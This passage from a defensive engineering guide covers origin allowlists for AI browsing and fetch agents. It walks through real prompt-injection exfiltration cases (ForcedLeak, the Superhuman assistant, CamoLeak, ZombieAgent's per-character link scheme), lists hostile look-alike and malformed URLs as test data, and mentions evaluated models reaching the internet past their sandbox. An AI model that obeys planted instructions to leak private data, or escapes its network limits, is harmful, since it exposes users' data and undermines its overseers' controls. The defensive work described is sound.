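- Read-writable origins are those where the agent may also click and type.

Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online grocer. The recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set. Instructions hidden in a recipe could not make the agent open the bank's site, and the grocer's site would be the only place the agent could enter what it had read.

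The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next step, reads web pages, so an attacker may influence it. The planner can propose new origins but can't add them. A gating function decides whether each proposed origin is relevant to the task, and Chrome keeps untrusted web content away from that function.

A variant of the User Alignment Critic gates new destinations. The critic is a separate Gemini model that compares proposed actions with the user's goal and receives only metadata about each action. It also vets the destination when a page tries to move to a new origin by itself.

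This shielding is incomplete because the critic's input presumably has to include the origin's name, and an attacker can register a name that suits the task. Kong and colleagues found that models often accept addresses containing reassuring words, so a domain that sounds like a recipe site might pass as relevant to a cooking task.

An agent can also leak private data to an approved origin through a URL's path and query. Chrome therefore uses a fixed rule, rather than a model's judgement, to restrict URLs written by the model to known, public ones. A URL that the agent has just built with the user's name in it should fail this check, because nobody has published it. Parker doesn't explain how Chrome determines that a URL is public.

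Parker states that the first version Google released tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. This may explain why Chrome with Gemini could still read a frame from another origin when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in January and February 2026.

### What Chrome's code does

Google's later account, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), describes an agent limited to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". It doesn't mention the two sets, so it is not evidence that the read-only set has been released.

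The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, gives a more exact picture of the checks on navigation. When the agent's tab is about to open an address, the program goes through these steps:

1. It consults the administrator's policy. An explicit permission or block settles the matter.
2. It consults a safety list, which takes account of both the current page and the destination and can also settle the matter.
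3. It allows the navigation if the destination has the same origin as the current page.
4. It checks whether the destination is a sensitive site, such as a bank. If so, it asks the user, unless the user has already confirmed that origin.
5. It allows any other origin that it has already approved for the task.
6. It treats whatever remains as a new origin. Depending on the settings, it lets the agent continue, asks the user or asks the Gemini service.

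Another Chromium (2025) file sets the defaults, which turn on the gating and the prompts for sensitive sites but turn off the confirmation of new origins. With these defaults, the agent can normally open any new site that is neither sensitive nor blocked, so the list of approved origins makes little difference. Google can override the defaults in released browsers, so users' copies may be stricter.

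Because the administrators' policy comes before the other steps, explicitly allowing a bank's site also removes the prompt the user would otherwise see.

Approvals in this design last only until the task ends. Chromium's overview of the code describes a separate execution engine for each task, and that engine holds the record of approved origins. The same function covers only whole-page navigation, so a developer who copies the design needs other checks for frames, images and requests from scripts.

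Chromium also has a trial setting that is useful for anyone introducing an allowlist. With it on, the browser requests a decision about each new origin and records the answer, but continues even if the answer is no, so the trial gives no protection. Before enforcing the rule, the developers can count how many legitimate tasks it would have interrupted.

### Limits for a particular task

Even a short list of origins can give an agent more access than its task requires. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prismata* that limits by domain are probably too coarse for browser agents, because a trusted shop's site also displays strangers' reviews. Their software, Prismata, sits between the agent and the browser and limits individual parts of a page.

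A web page is a tree of elements, with each button or link nested inside larger ones. For each button, Prismata extracts the chain of elements from the top of the page down to it. A model receives only this chain and the user's task, and decides whether the task requires the button. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision, because it isn't in the chain.

A second check goes down the chain one element at a time to detect signs of outside content, such as a "Reviews" heading. Prismata then removes everything below that point or makes it read-only. Ordinary code applies the stricter of the two results. An agent that is buying a bow tie therefore can't press the button for account settings, even if a review contains an instruction to press it.

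Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent and three kinds of malicious pop-up:

| Average result | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

With no attack, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. In a separate set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised model costs from $1.11 to $1.62 and the total time spent on model requests from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, although some of those requests can run at the same time.

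These results don't show that Prismata is better than an origin allowlist. All three pop-ups tried to send the agent to a malicious website, which an allowlist would have refused to open. In a more relevant test, the attack tried to change the user's email address through the site's own settings page. It succeeded once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, a difference too small to prove much. Prismata also examines only text and can't stop an attack that needs no more access than the task does.

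Vardanyan recommends a simpler approach, which is to build several specialised agents, each with its own short list. An agent that moves customer records into Salesforce would reach only the customer database and Salesforce. Vardanyan describes three types:

- Assistants can read and summarise pages but have no tools for clicking or typing.
- Research agents can move around a fixed set of domains, but the software stops them from using buttons with labels such as "send", "post" or "delete".
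- Data-entry agents fill in particular forms and often can't leave the site.

The advantage is that no model has to work out the list while exposed to an attack. The evidence, though, is one developer's experience. Vardanyan's agent completed 45 of 53 challenges in WebGames, a test of how well agents use websites, but the paper doesn't measure how many attacks the allowlists stopped.

Websites could also publish their own limits for agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, modelled on the `robots.txt` file that tells search engines which pages to skip. A site could use it to forbid clicks on certain buttons, limit an agent to ten posts an hour or require a person's confirmation. The researchers wrote programs to read and generate these files, but they didn't run an experiment. Agents can ignore the file,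 and the proposal deliberately leaves enforcement to each site.

An agent's developer should let a manifest narrow what the agent does on an approved origin, but never let it add an origin to the allowlist, because an attacker can publish a manifest too. A manifest may contain natural-language instructions, which Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat as untrusted. It may also point to an API on another host, and that URL has to pass the origin check like any other.

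### From a week of logs to a list

For most agents, a person will still have to write the allowlist. The best starting point is a record of what the agent requests during a trial run, because people forget some of the sites it needs and add others just in case. The agent should do typical work during the trial, but without real secrets, since nothing is blocking its requests yet.

Suppose a team has an agent that answers questions about its software. The agent's fetch tool reads text but doesn't load images or run scripts. The team logs all requests from 2 to 8 November 2026 and groups them by origin. The names and numbers here are invented.

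| Origin | Requests | Tasks | What the team finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com` | 412 | 63 | The product's documentation | Add |
| `https://images.example.org` | 140 | 40 | Image links that the agent tried to read as pages | Leave out |
| `https://api.example.com:8443` | 96 | 31 | Version numbers | Add |
| `https://packages.example.net` | 58 | 20 | Release notes | Add |
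| `http://docs.example.com` | 37 | 22 | Old links that redirect to `https` | Leave out and correct the links |
| `https://pages.example` | 6 | 2 | A tutorial on a host shared by many users | Leave out and save a copy of the tutorial |
| `https://collect.attacker.example` | 3 | 1 | Queries containing text from a user's file | Leave out and investigate |
| `https://status.example.net` | 1 | 1 | Reports of service failures | Add |

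Request counts alone are not enough to decide which origins to allow. The image host received the second-most requests but contributes nothing to the answers, while the status page received only one request and will be essential during an outage. The team also counts how many tasks requested each origin, because a single hijacked task can produce hundreds of requests.

The logs need protection because a URL's path or query may contain private data. The team can restrict access to the full URLs and delete them after a few weeks, keeping only the origins and counts.

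Four origins remain. Each entry has an owner who can explain it, a reason and a review date:

```js
const entries = [
  { origin: "https://docs.example.com", owner: "Mina",
    reason: "product documentation", review: "2027-05-10" },
  { origin: "https://api.example.com:8443", owner: "Tom",
    reason: "current version numbers", review: "2027-02-10" },
  { origin: "https://packages.example.net", owner: "Tom",
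    reason: "release notes", review: "2027-02-10" },
  { origin: "https://status.example.net", owner: "Mina",
    reason: "outage reports", review: "2027-05-10" },
];
```

The reason for allowing an origin should be specific enough that someone else can tell when it no longer applies. "Needed by the agent" is too vague because it will still look true in five years.

People ignore review dates unless something happens when they pass. The program can drop overdue entries when it loads the list, using `loadEntry` from the earlier JavaScript checker:

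```js
const today = new Date().toISOString().slice(0, 10);
const allowed = new Set(entries
  .filter((entry) => entry.review >= today)
  .map((entry) => loadEntry(entry.origin)));
```

The program can compare the dates as text because they put the year first. An entry with no review date also fails the comparison, so nobody can create a permanent entry by leaving the date out. The program should warn the owner two weeks before a review is due. Otherwise, the owner will first learn that a review is overdue when the agent stops working. A program that runs continuously also has to reload the list every day.

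### Keeping the list current

The list should be stored where the agent can't write. Lee and colleagues' agent A1 could turn off its own approval prompts because the setting was in a project file. A coding agent's list should therefore be outside the project folder and belong to a different user account. If the team keeps it in a code repository, a person should have to approve each change, and the agent's credentials must not let it give that approval. The agent also shouldn't be able to restart the checker with a different file.

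The team then reviews the refusals, weekly at first and monthly once there are few surprises. By February 2027, its records might contain these cases:

| Record | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 44 refusals for `https://learn.example.com` in 19 tasks | Part of the documentation has moved | Confirm the move with the documentation's owner, then add the origin |
| 200 refusals for `https://docs.example.com.attacker.example` in one task | An attempted bypass | Find the page that supplied the link |
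| No requests to `https://packages.example.net` since December | The release notes have moved to the documentation site | Remove the entry |
| No requests to `https://status.example.net` | There have been no outages | Keep the entry if its owner still wants it |

Frequent refusals are not a reason to approve a site. An attacker who can influence the agent can fill the log with requests for a domain until the team appears to need it. The same risk arises if a program automatically adds every frequently refused origin, or if a model reads the log and recommends additions, since the attacker may have written part of it.

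Removing an entry is usually easy to reverse. If somebody still needs the site, the refusal will appear in the log and the owner can restore the entry after checking it again. Unused entries accumulate because leaving them in place causes no visible problems.

### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

In 2025, the security firm Noma found an abandoned entry of this kind at Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets employees ask an AI agent about the customer records their company stores in Salesforce's software. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak.

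The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a form that lets members of the public send their details to a company's sales staff. An attacker could put instructions in the form and wait for an employee to ask the agent about that entry. Willison's *ForcedLeak* reproduces the demonstration text, which mixed harmless questions, such as what colour red and yellow make, with a request for the email addresses of other potential customers. It also contained an instruction to display an image from `cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com`, with the email addresses in the image's URL. Loading the image would send the addresses to whoever ran that server.

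Salesforce defended against this with a Content Security Policy, a list of the hosts from which a browser may load a page's content. But the list included `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain Salesforce had let expire. According to BeyondMachines, the researchers bought it for $5. From then on, the browser allowed requests to a server they controlled.

A stricter comparison would not have helped, because the request went to a host that the policy allowed. Encryption would not have helped either, since the new owner of a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

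Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing its Trusted URLs list for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products. The details became public on 25 September.

Salesforce also recovered the domain. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company as promising that the services behind Agentforce "will enforce the Trusted URL allowlist", so that an injected prompt can't make them call or generate malicious links. Enforcement blocks destinations that were never on the list, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak if the new list had also included the lapsed domain. Recovering the domain and maintaining the entries were therefore just as necessary. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma describing the new controls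 as a way to keep the trusted domains properly maintained.

An organisation can prevent the same mistake with its own domains by removing them from every allowlist before letting them expire. This includes the allowlists in browser policies and proxy settings as well as the agent's. Keeping an old domain registered costs a few dollars a year and also protects forgotten copies of the list.

For other people's domains, a program can check the registration records every week and alert the entry's owner when a domain has expired or has a new registration date. An expired `.com` name usually has a grace period of several weeks before it returns to general sale, although some registrars auction names sooner. These checks can miss a domain that is sold while its registration is still valid. The entry's owner is more likely to notice such a change, for instance because the documentation has moved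 or the company has closed, and should remove the entry then instead of waiting for the review date.

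## What an allowed origin can still be misused for

An origin check controls where a request goes, but not what the request contains or what the response returns. An attacker who can't get past the check can therefore look for something useful on an allowed site, such as a form that anyone can create or a page that anyone can edit.

Anthropic warns that the network filter in Claude Code's sandbox restricts domains but doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic, and that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` may let data out. Docker gives the same warning about its sandboxes and also uses `github.com` as the example.

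### Approved sites that collect data for strangers

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, used a Content Security Policy to limit where the browser could send requests. The policy allowed `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there and write a link that submits an answer as soon as a browser opens it.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the security company's researchers exploited this. They sent a user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, Superhuman's assistant put the contents of other emails into a link to the researchers' form and displayed the link as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and the user never had to open the malicious one. PromptArmor reported the flaw on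 a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday.

An allowlist may include a service built to record requests. According to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the default allowlist for the browser agent in Google's code editor Antigravity included `webhook.site`. Anyone can create an address there and read every request sent to it. Programmers use such services for testing, which may explain why it was on the list. In PromptArmor's test, instructions hidden in an online programming guide made the agent collect cloud credentials and open a `webhook.site` URL containing them.

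Attackers can also steal data through the agent vendor's own service. In October 2025, Claude's code-running tool could by default contact only a short list of hosts, mostly for installing software packages. The list also included `api.anthropic.com`, which accepts file uploads. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a post on a security blog, explains that the API key sent with an upload determines whose account receives the file. Instructions planted in a document made Claude use the attacker's key to upload a user's earlier conversation. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes another attack that used the same API.

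In each case the scheme, host and port were correct, but the data went to the wrong account, and an origin doesn't identify an account. If the account appears in the URL's path, a path entry can restrict which account the agent reaches. If a key determines the account, a proxy that decrypts the traffic can add the user's key and refuse any request that already contains another one. Embrace The Red similarly proposes letting Claude's sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

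Before approving an origin, a developer should check whether a stranger could open an account there and use it to see what visitors send. Many popular sites allow this. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, calls finding domains that can't leak data "a tricky proposition".

### Approved sites that fetch other addresses

Translation services, web archives and image proxies fetch other addresses on request. These relays are harder to control than redirects because they make the second request themselves, so neither the fetch tool nor an egress proxy can check that connection.

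GitHub runs an image proxy called Camo. When a project page includes an image from another site, GitHub replaces the image's address with one at `camo.githubusercontent.com`, and Camo fetches the image. GitHub signs each replacement address cryptographically, so nobody else can create a valid one.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how an attacker could use Camo to get private source code out of Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant. The browser loaded images only from GitHub's own hosts, and the signatures prevented the model from writing a new address with data in it. But an attacker could get GitHub to sign a set of addresses in advance, then plant instructions that made the assistant choose among them. Camo's requests to the attacker's server revealed the choices and therefore the private text. GitHub fixed the flaw in August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat.

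Allowing an unrestricted relay in effect allows the whole web, so a developer should approve a relay only if it has its own allowlist. Anthropic similarly advises developers to make sure that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain can't use that domain to trigger other network requests. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet through a package service that their isolated environment allowed them to contact (OpenAI, 2026).

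### Approved pages that contain instructions

An approved origin can also be the source of a prompt injection. Legit Security put instructions in a hidden comment, an ordinary GitHub feature, on a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The instructions affected any user who asked Copilot Chat about that page, and the assistant had the same access to private projects as that user. In one test, it recommended a malicious software package. That attack can work without a forbidden request if the user trusts the answer.

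OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its guide to internet access for Codex, gives a similar example. A user asks the agent to fix a problem described on GitHub, and the description includes a command that sends information about the latest code change to an outside server. An allowlist containing only GitHub would block the request to that server but still let the agent read the command.

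Filtering out malicious text is unreliable. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recent injections to the tricks fraudsters use on people. One example from 2025, an email that posed as a follow-up about a company's restructuring, worked in 50% of tests. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such attacks because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI recommends designing agents so that a successful injection can do little damage.

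### Opening only URLs the agent was given

One way to limit the damage is to let an agent open a URL it was given but not one it composed. This covers a gap in an origin list, while the list covers a gap in this rule:

| Requested URL | Origin allowlist | Rule on the URL's source |
|---|---|---|
| An approved site's search page, with a stolen name as the query | Allowed | Refused: the model wrote the URL |
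| An approved site's search page, with the user's question as the query | Allowed | Refused, for the same reason |
| An unlisted site's address, typed by the user | Refused | Allowed |
| An attacker's link in a document that the user pasted | Refused | Allowed, if pasted text counts as a source |

The rule's drawback, shown in the second row, is that the agent can't use a site's own search page. But the rule would have stopped the Superhuman and Antigravity attacks, in which the model had to write private data into a URL. It would not have stopped the upload to Anthropic's API, which came from code that Claude ran rather than from a fetch tool.

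Anthropic's web fetch tool enforces a version of this rule, and *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, specifies which sources count. A URL doesn't qualify if it appears only in Claude's own output, in the system prompt or in the results of Anthropic's code-execution tool. But URLs in results from the developer's own tools do qualify by default, even if those results repeat text that Claude wrote. So if one of those tools runs code for Claude, Claude can print a URL it has composed and then open it. The developer can exclude that tool with the `url_sources` setting.

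The tool also refuses URLs that seem to contain a password or API key, unless the secret appears in the system prompt or in the text of a user's message. This check would not catch a stolen name or medical detail.

OpenAI checks URLs against an index built by a crawler that records public URLs and has no access to users' conversations. The agent opens a URL automatically only if it matches one in the index. Otherwise the software instructs the agent to try another site or prompts the user. A URL containing someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index, because the crawler has never had access to that data. The index can't cover a company's internal pages, so an agent that reads those needs a different rule.

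OpenAI presents this as an improvement on lists of trusted sites, which it says miss redirects and cause so many warnings that users stop reading them. Checking every redirect solves the first problem. The second is a real problem for a general assistant but less so for an agent with a narrow job, which can use both a short origin list and a rule on the URL's source.

### What a choice of links reveals

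A model that can't write its own URLs can still leak information by choosing which link to open. If an attacker prepares N links and can see which one the model opens, the choice reveals up to log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice between two links can reveal 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 can reveal 10.

If the agent opens k links in a known order, there are Nᵏ possible sequences, which can reveal up to k × log₂ N bits. The table gives the smallest number of requests that could leak two kinds of secret:

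| Prepared links | Bits per request | Ten random digits (33.2 bits) | Random key (128 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 34 requests | 128 requests |
| 37 | 5.2 | 7 requests | 25 requests |
| 1,024 | 10 | 4 requests | 13 requests |

Seven requests would not look unusual from an agent that is researching a question.

The security company Radware used this principle against ChatGPT in an attack called ZombieAgent, published on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from altering URLs. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email whose instructions included a prepared link for each of 37 characters (letters, digits and the space), so that ChatGPT could spell out private data by opening the links. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account.

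OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware's report. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if it appears in a public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

Anthropic's `web_fetch` tool had a related weakness, which Ayush Paul found and Willison (2026) describes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. The tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so a malicious site could offer a new set of links on every page. The links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which were available to it from earlier conversations.

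Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. According to Willison, it then stopped `web_fetch` from following links in the pages it fetched. But Anthropic's API documentation still lists earlier fetch results as an accepted source by default, so the fix may not apply to developers who use the API. They can exclude those results when they define the tool:

```json
"url_sources": {
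  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "except",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_fetch" }]
  }
}
```

With this setting, the agent can still use URLs from search results, but it can no longer follow a link from one documentation page to the next unless the URL also appears in another accepted source.

An origin allowlist would have stopped both attacks, because the links led to the attackers' own hosts. An attack like CamoLeak could pass both an origin allowlist and Anthropic's rule, because its prepared links lead to an approved relay.

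OpenAI's index makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker with a large website probably has enough indexed pages to represent every letter and digit. The post suggests caching pages or refusing to open the same URL twice in a session. Either measure would disrupt a scheme that reuses one link for each letter, but in theory would barely reduce how much an attacker can learn. A sequence of ten different links chosen from 37 can reveal about 50 bits, compared with 52 if links can repeat.

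### Limits on requests and data

**Read-only methods.** OpenAI lets developers restrict Codex's cloud tasks to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, the HTTP methods meant for reading. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar mode in the command-line version. It also blocks connections through SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't check whether the encrypted traffic inside them is read-only.

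This restriction would have stopped the file upload to Anthropic's API. It would not have protected Superhuman's users, because browsers load images with `GET` and Google Forms accepted answers sent that way. It also doesn't stop a server from logging the URLs it receives. It is still worth turning on for an agent that only reads, since it has little downside.

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets use separate lists of origins for reading and writing. For a fetch tool, this separation helps only if the software treats opening any URL the agent composes as writing. Otherwise the agent can send data to a read-only origin in the URL's query string. A workable rule is to let the agent open only URLs it was given when the origin is on the reading list, and to let it compose URLs and submit forms only for origins on a much shorter writing list.

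A limit on URL length protects large files better than short secrets. Anthropic's fetch tool rejects URLs longer than 250 characters. If 200 of those characters are free and each can be one of 64 symbols, a single URL can carry 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. This is enough for a password or an API key, but a 30 MB file would take 200,000 requests.

A limit on the number of requests is more useful when the agent can't compose URLs. Anthropic's `max_uses` setting has no default, so the developer has to choose a value. With a limit of five and 37 prepared links, an attacker gets at most 26 bits. This is far too little to leak a random key, but it can distinguish 69 million possibilities, so it could reveal a surname or a diagnosis. The limit also resets with each turn of the conversation.

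When OpenAI's software detects that an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Users can judge whether to share that information more easily than they can judge an unfamiliar address.

The most dependable way to prevent data theft is to give a browsing agent no private data. An older version of Anthropic's documentation advised developers to use web fetch only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Private data includes the product's memory of earlier conversations, which leaked in the July 2026 attack on Claude.

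A partial separation between an agent's features can fail to stop an attack. According to Radware, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connected service, such as Gmail, in the same chat. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the service, and Radware's attack relied on that order.

Many assistants are useful because they combine private data with the web. A developer can divide the work between two agents, one that browses without private data and one that has private data but no web access. The user or fixed code must supply the browsing agent's search queries, not the agent with private data, because a query can carry a secret as easily as a URL can. A malicious page could still mislead the private agent through the text the browsing agent returns, so the program that displays the private agent's answers must not load images or links automatically.

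## Testing a checker

A reviewer approving a checker can run it on chosen URLs and read its code. The reviewer should run it first, because a test also covers the HTTP client that acts on the checker's decision.

### The test table

The cases below assume an allowlist with two origins, `https://docs.example.com` and `https://api.example.com:8443`. The number beside each category is a sensible minimum number of test cases, and the rows are examples.

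| Category and number of cases | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid URLs, 8 | `https://docs.example.com/guides?lang=en` | Allow |
| | `https://DOCS.example.com:443/` | Allow |
| | `https://api.example.com:8443/v1` | Allow |
| Look-alike hosts, 8 | `https://docs.example.com.attacker.example/` | Refuse |
| | `https://docs-example.com/` | Refuse |
| | `https://attacker.example/?u=https://docs.example.com/` | Refuse |
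| Userinfo, 4 | `https://docs.example.com:x@attacker.example/` | Refuse |
| | `https://alice@docs.example.com/` | Refuse |
| Wrong scheme or port, 6 | `http://docs.example.com/` | Refuse |
| | `https://docs.example.com:8443/` | Refuse |
| | `blob:https://docs.example.com/1` | Refuse |
| Malformed text, 12 | `https://attacker.example\@docs.example.com/` | Refuse |
| | `https://docs.example.com\@attacker.example/` | Refuse, or contact only `docs.example.com` |
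| | `https:attacker.example/` | Refuse |
| IP spellings, 8 | `https://2130706433/` | Refuse |
| | `https://[::ffff:127.0.0.1]/` | Refuse |
| Redirects, 6 | Approved page to `https://attacker.example/` | Stop before the second request |
| | One approved origin to the other | Follow without the first origin's secret, or refuse |

Each allowlist entry has four valid cases. Without them, a checker that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The malformed cases cover six forms (backslashes, tabs, missing slashes, extra slashes, percent-encoding and spaces). Each form is tried with the approved and hostile hosts in both orders, because vLLM's fix corrected one order and broke the other. The IP cases cover five spellings of an IPv4 address, the IPv6 loopback address, an IPv4-mapped address and the cloud metadata address.

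*ToFu* (2026), which tests agent tools with generated inputs, has similar URL checks. These also reject overlong URLs, so a very long address is a useful extra test case.

### Recording where the request goes

Testing only the checker's verdict would have missed the Open WebUI flaw, in which the client contacted a different host from the one the checker had approved.

Tests that look for particular text in the source code are weaker still. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built from real vulnerabilities, many with inherited tests. Some of those tests would pass a program if its author added certain comments. The researchers rewrote them all to attack the running program and observe what it did. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of AI-written code, also judges programs by what happens when they run.

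For a Python fetch tool that uses `requests`, the test program can replace the DNS lookup with one that records every name and returns the address of a local listener:

```python
import socket, threading

lookups, received = [], []
redirects = {b"/away": b"http://attacker.example/x"}
listener = socket.create_server(("127.0.0.1", 0))
address = listener.getsockname()

def serve():
    while True:
        connection, _ = listener.accept()
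        with connection:
            data = connection.recv(65536)
            received.append(data)
            path = (data.split(b" ") + [b""])[1]
            reply = b"HTTP/1.1 200 OK\r\n"
            if path in redirects:
                reply = (b"HTTP/1.1 302 Found\r\nLocation: "
                         + redirects[path] + b"\r\n")
            connection.sendall(reply + b"Content-Length: 0\r\n"
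                               b"Connection: close\r\n\r\n")

def fake_lookup(host, port, *args, **kwargs):
    lookups.append((host, port))
    return [(socket.AF_INET, socket.SOCK_STREAM, 6, "", address)]

threading.Thread(target=serve, daemon=True).start()
socket.getaddrinfo = fake_lookup

def contacted(url):
    lookups.clear()
    received.clear()
    try:
        fetch_tool(url)        # the agent's real tool, checker included
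    except Exception:
        pass
    return set(lookups)
```

For a valid URL, `contacted` should return exactly one pair, such as `("docs.example.com", 443)`. For a refused URL, it should return an empty set. Looking up a refused host counts as a failure even if no connection follows, because the lookup sends the name to whoever runs the domain's DNS server, and an allowlist checker can refuse a host without looking it up.

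The listener doesn't support TLS, so an `https` request fails, but only after the lookup has identified the destination. Redirect tests need a complete exchange, which is easiest to get by giving the tool a test allowlist with an `http` entry. `contacted("http://docs.example.com/away")` should then return only `docs.example.com`, port 80. `received` holds the requests, so a test can also confirm that the tool didn't forward a secret header when it followed a redirect.

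A tool that blocks private addresses will also block the listener, so it needs an exception for the listener's address during these tests. Its address check needs separate tests. The machine should have no proxy settings, or the harness will record the proxy's name for every URL. Some other clients skip the lookup when the URL already contains an IP address, so the tests should run in a container without internet access. For a browser agent, Chromium's `--host-resolver-rules` option can map every hostname to the listener's address.

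The harness needs testing as well. Wu and colleagues ran each of their tasks with a correct solution, which had to pass, and with an empty one, which had to fail. A URL checker's harness can be tested similarly by swapping in three deliberately bad checkers. The first approves everything, so every refusal case should fail. The second refuses everything, so every valid case should fail. The third uses `startsWith` without a final slash, so the longer-domain case should fail. If any of these checkers passes every test, the tests aren't reaching the tool.

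### Comparing the two parsers

A table contains only tricks that somebody already knows. Comparison testing can find new ones. It gives each URL to the parser the checker uses and to the parser the client uses, and reports every difference:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit
from urllib3.util import parse_url

def checker_view(url):
    u = urlsplit(url)
    return u.scheme, u.hostname, u.port

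def client_view(url):
    u = parse_url(url)
    return u.scheme, u.host, u.port

def attempt(view, url):
    try:
        return view(url)
    except ValueError:
        return "rejected"

for url in test_urls:
    a, b = attempt(checker_view, url), attempt(client_view, url)
    if a != b:
        print(repr(url), a, b)
```

If the checker sends a rebuilt URL, `client_view` should get the rebuilt one.

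Kallus and Smith distinguish two kinds of difference between parsers. In the first, one parser accepts the URL and the other rejects it. In the second, both accept it but split it into different parts. The second kind is more dangerous because the request goes ahead. Such a difference matters even if neither host is on the allowlist, since an attacker can put an approved name wherever the checker reads the host.

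In one of their tests, they gave six Python parsers the URL `e.vil://go.od`. Five took `e.vil` as the scheme and `go.od` as the host. urllib3 didn't allow dots in a scheme, so it took `e.vil` as the host and the rest as a path. An attacker could use a URL of the same form, such as `attacker.example://docs.example.com/`. Python's standard parser finds the approved host, and urllib3, as it behaved in 2023, finds the attacker's. A checker that compares only hosts would approve this URL. The Python checker shown earlier refuses it because the scheme is neither `http` nor `https`. The reviewer can record the difference as explained and add the URL to the refusal cases, in case someone later removes the scheme test.

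Some differences between parsers are only in notation. For example, urllib3 keeps the square brackets around an IPv6 address, while `urlsplit` removes them. Kallus and Smith reduced repeats by ignoring any URL that made the parsers follow the same code paths as an earlier one.

Comparing two parsers can't reveal a mistake that both make. All six parsers accepted `http://|.com`, although both URL specifications forbid `|` in a host. Catching such a mistake requires checking each parser's output against a list of correct answers.

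### Sources of test URLs

The best public list of test cases is the URL suite in web-platform-tests, the shared test collection for browsers. Its main file, `urltestdata.json`, can be used to test any URL parser. Each case has an `input`, a `base` (the page address for a relative link, or `null`), and either `failure: true` or the expected value of each part of the URL, usually including the origin. A second file, `toascii.json`, tests how international domain names are converted, with `null` where the conversion should fail.

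These tests are for parsers, so they need a small adaptation to test a checker. For example, WHATWG's list of errors includes `https://exam%70le.org`. `%70` decodes to the letter p, so the expected origin is `https://example.org`. The test program puts that origin on a temporary allowlist and passes the input to the fetch tool. The JavaScript checker shown earlier allows the input and the tool contacts `example.org`, which is correct. The Python checker refuses it, which is strict but safe. The test fails only if the tool contacts some other host. For a case marked `failure`, the tool should not contact any host.

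### Reading the code

A reviewer can start by searching for operations that treat a URL as text:

`grep -rnE 'startsWith|startswith|endsWith|endswith|includes\(|indexOf|netloc|split\(|replace\(|unquote|decodeURI' src/`

Many of the results will be harmless, but the reviewer should closely read those in code that runs between the model's request and the comparison with the list. A second search, for `fetch(`, `requests.`, `urlopen` and anything that starts a shell command, finds code that can reach the network without calling the checker. The reviewer should then follow one URL from the tool's input to the client and confirm that the client receives the value the checker returned.

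CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching code for security flaws, automates part of this. GitHub's *Incomplete URL substring sanitization* describes a Python query that flags code that checks a host name using `in`, or using `endswith` without a leading dot. According to Peng and colleagues, the rule also covers `startswith`. The JavaScript edition adds that `includes` is unsafe even on the parsed host. *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames* covers patterns with unescaped dots, and *Full server-side request forgery* covers requests whose whole URL comes from a user. That last query may not treat a model's tool call as user input, so a developer should check whether it reports anything on code known to be unsafe.

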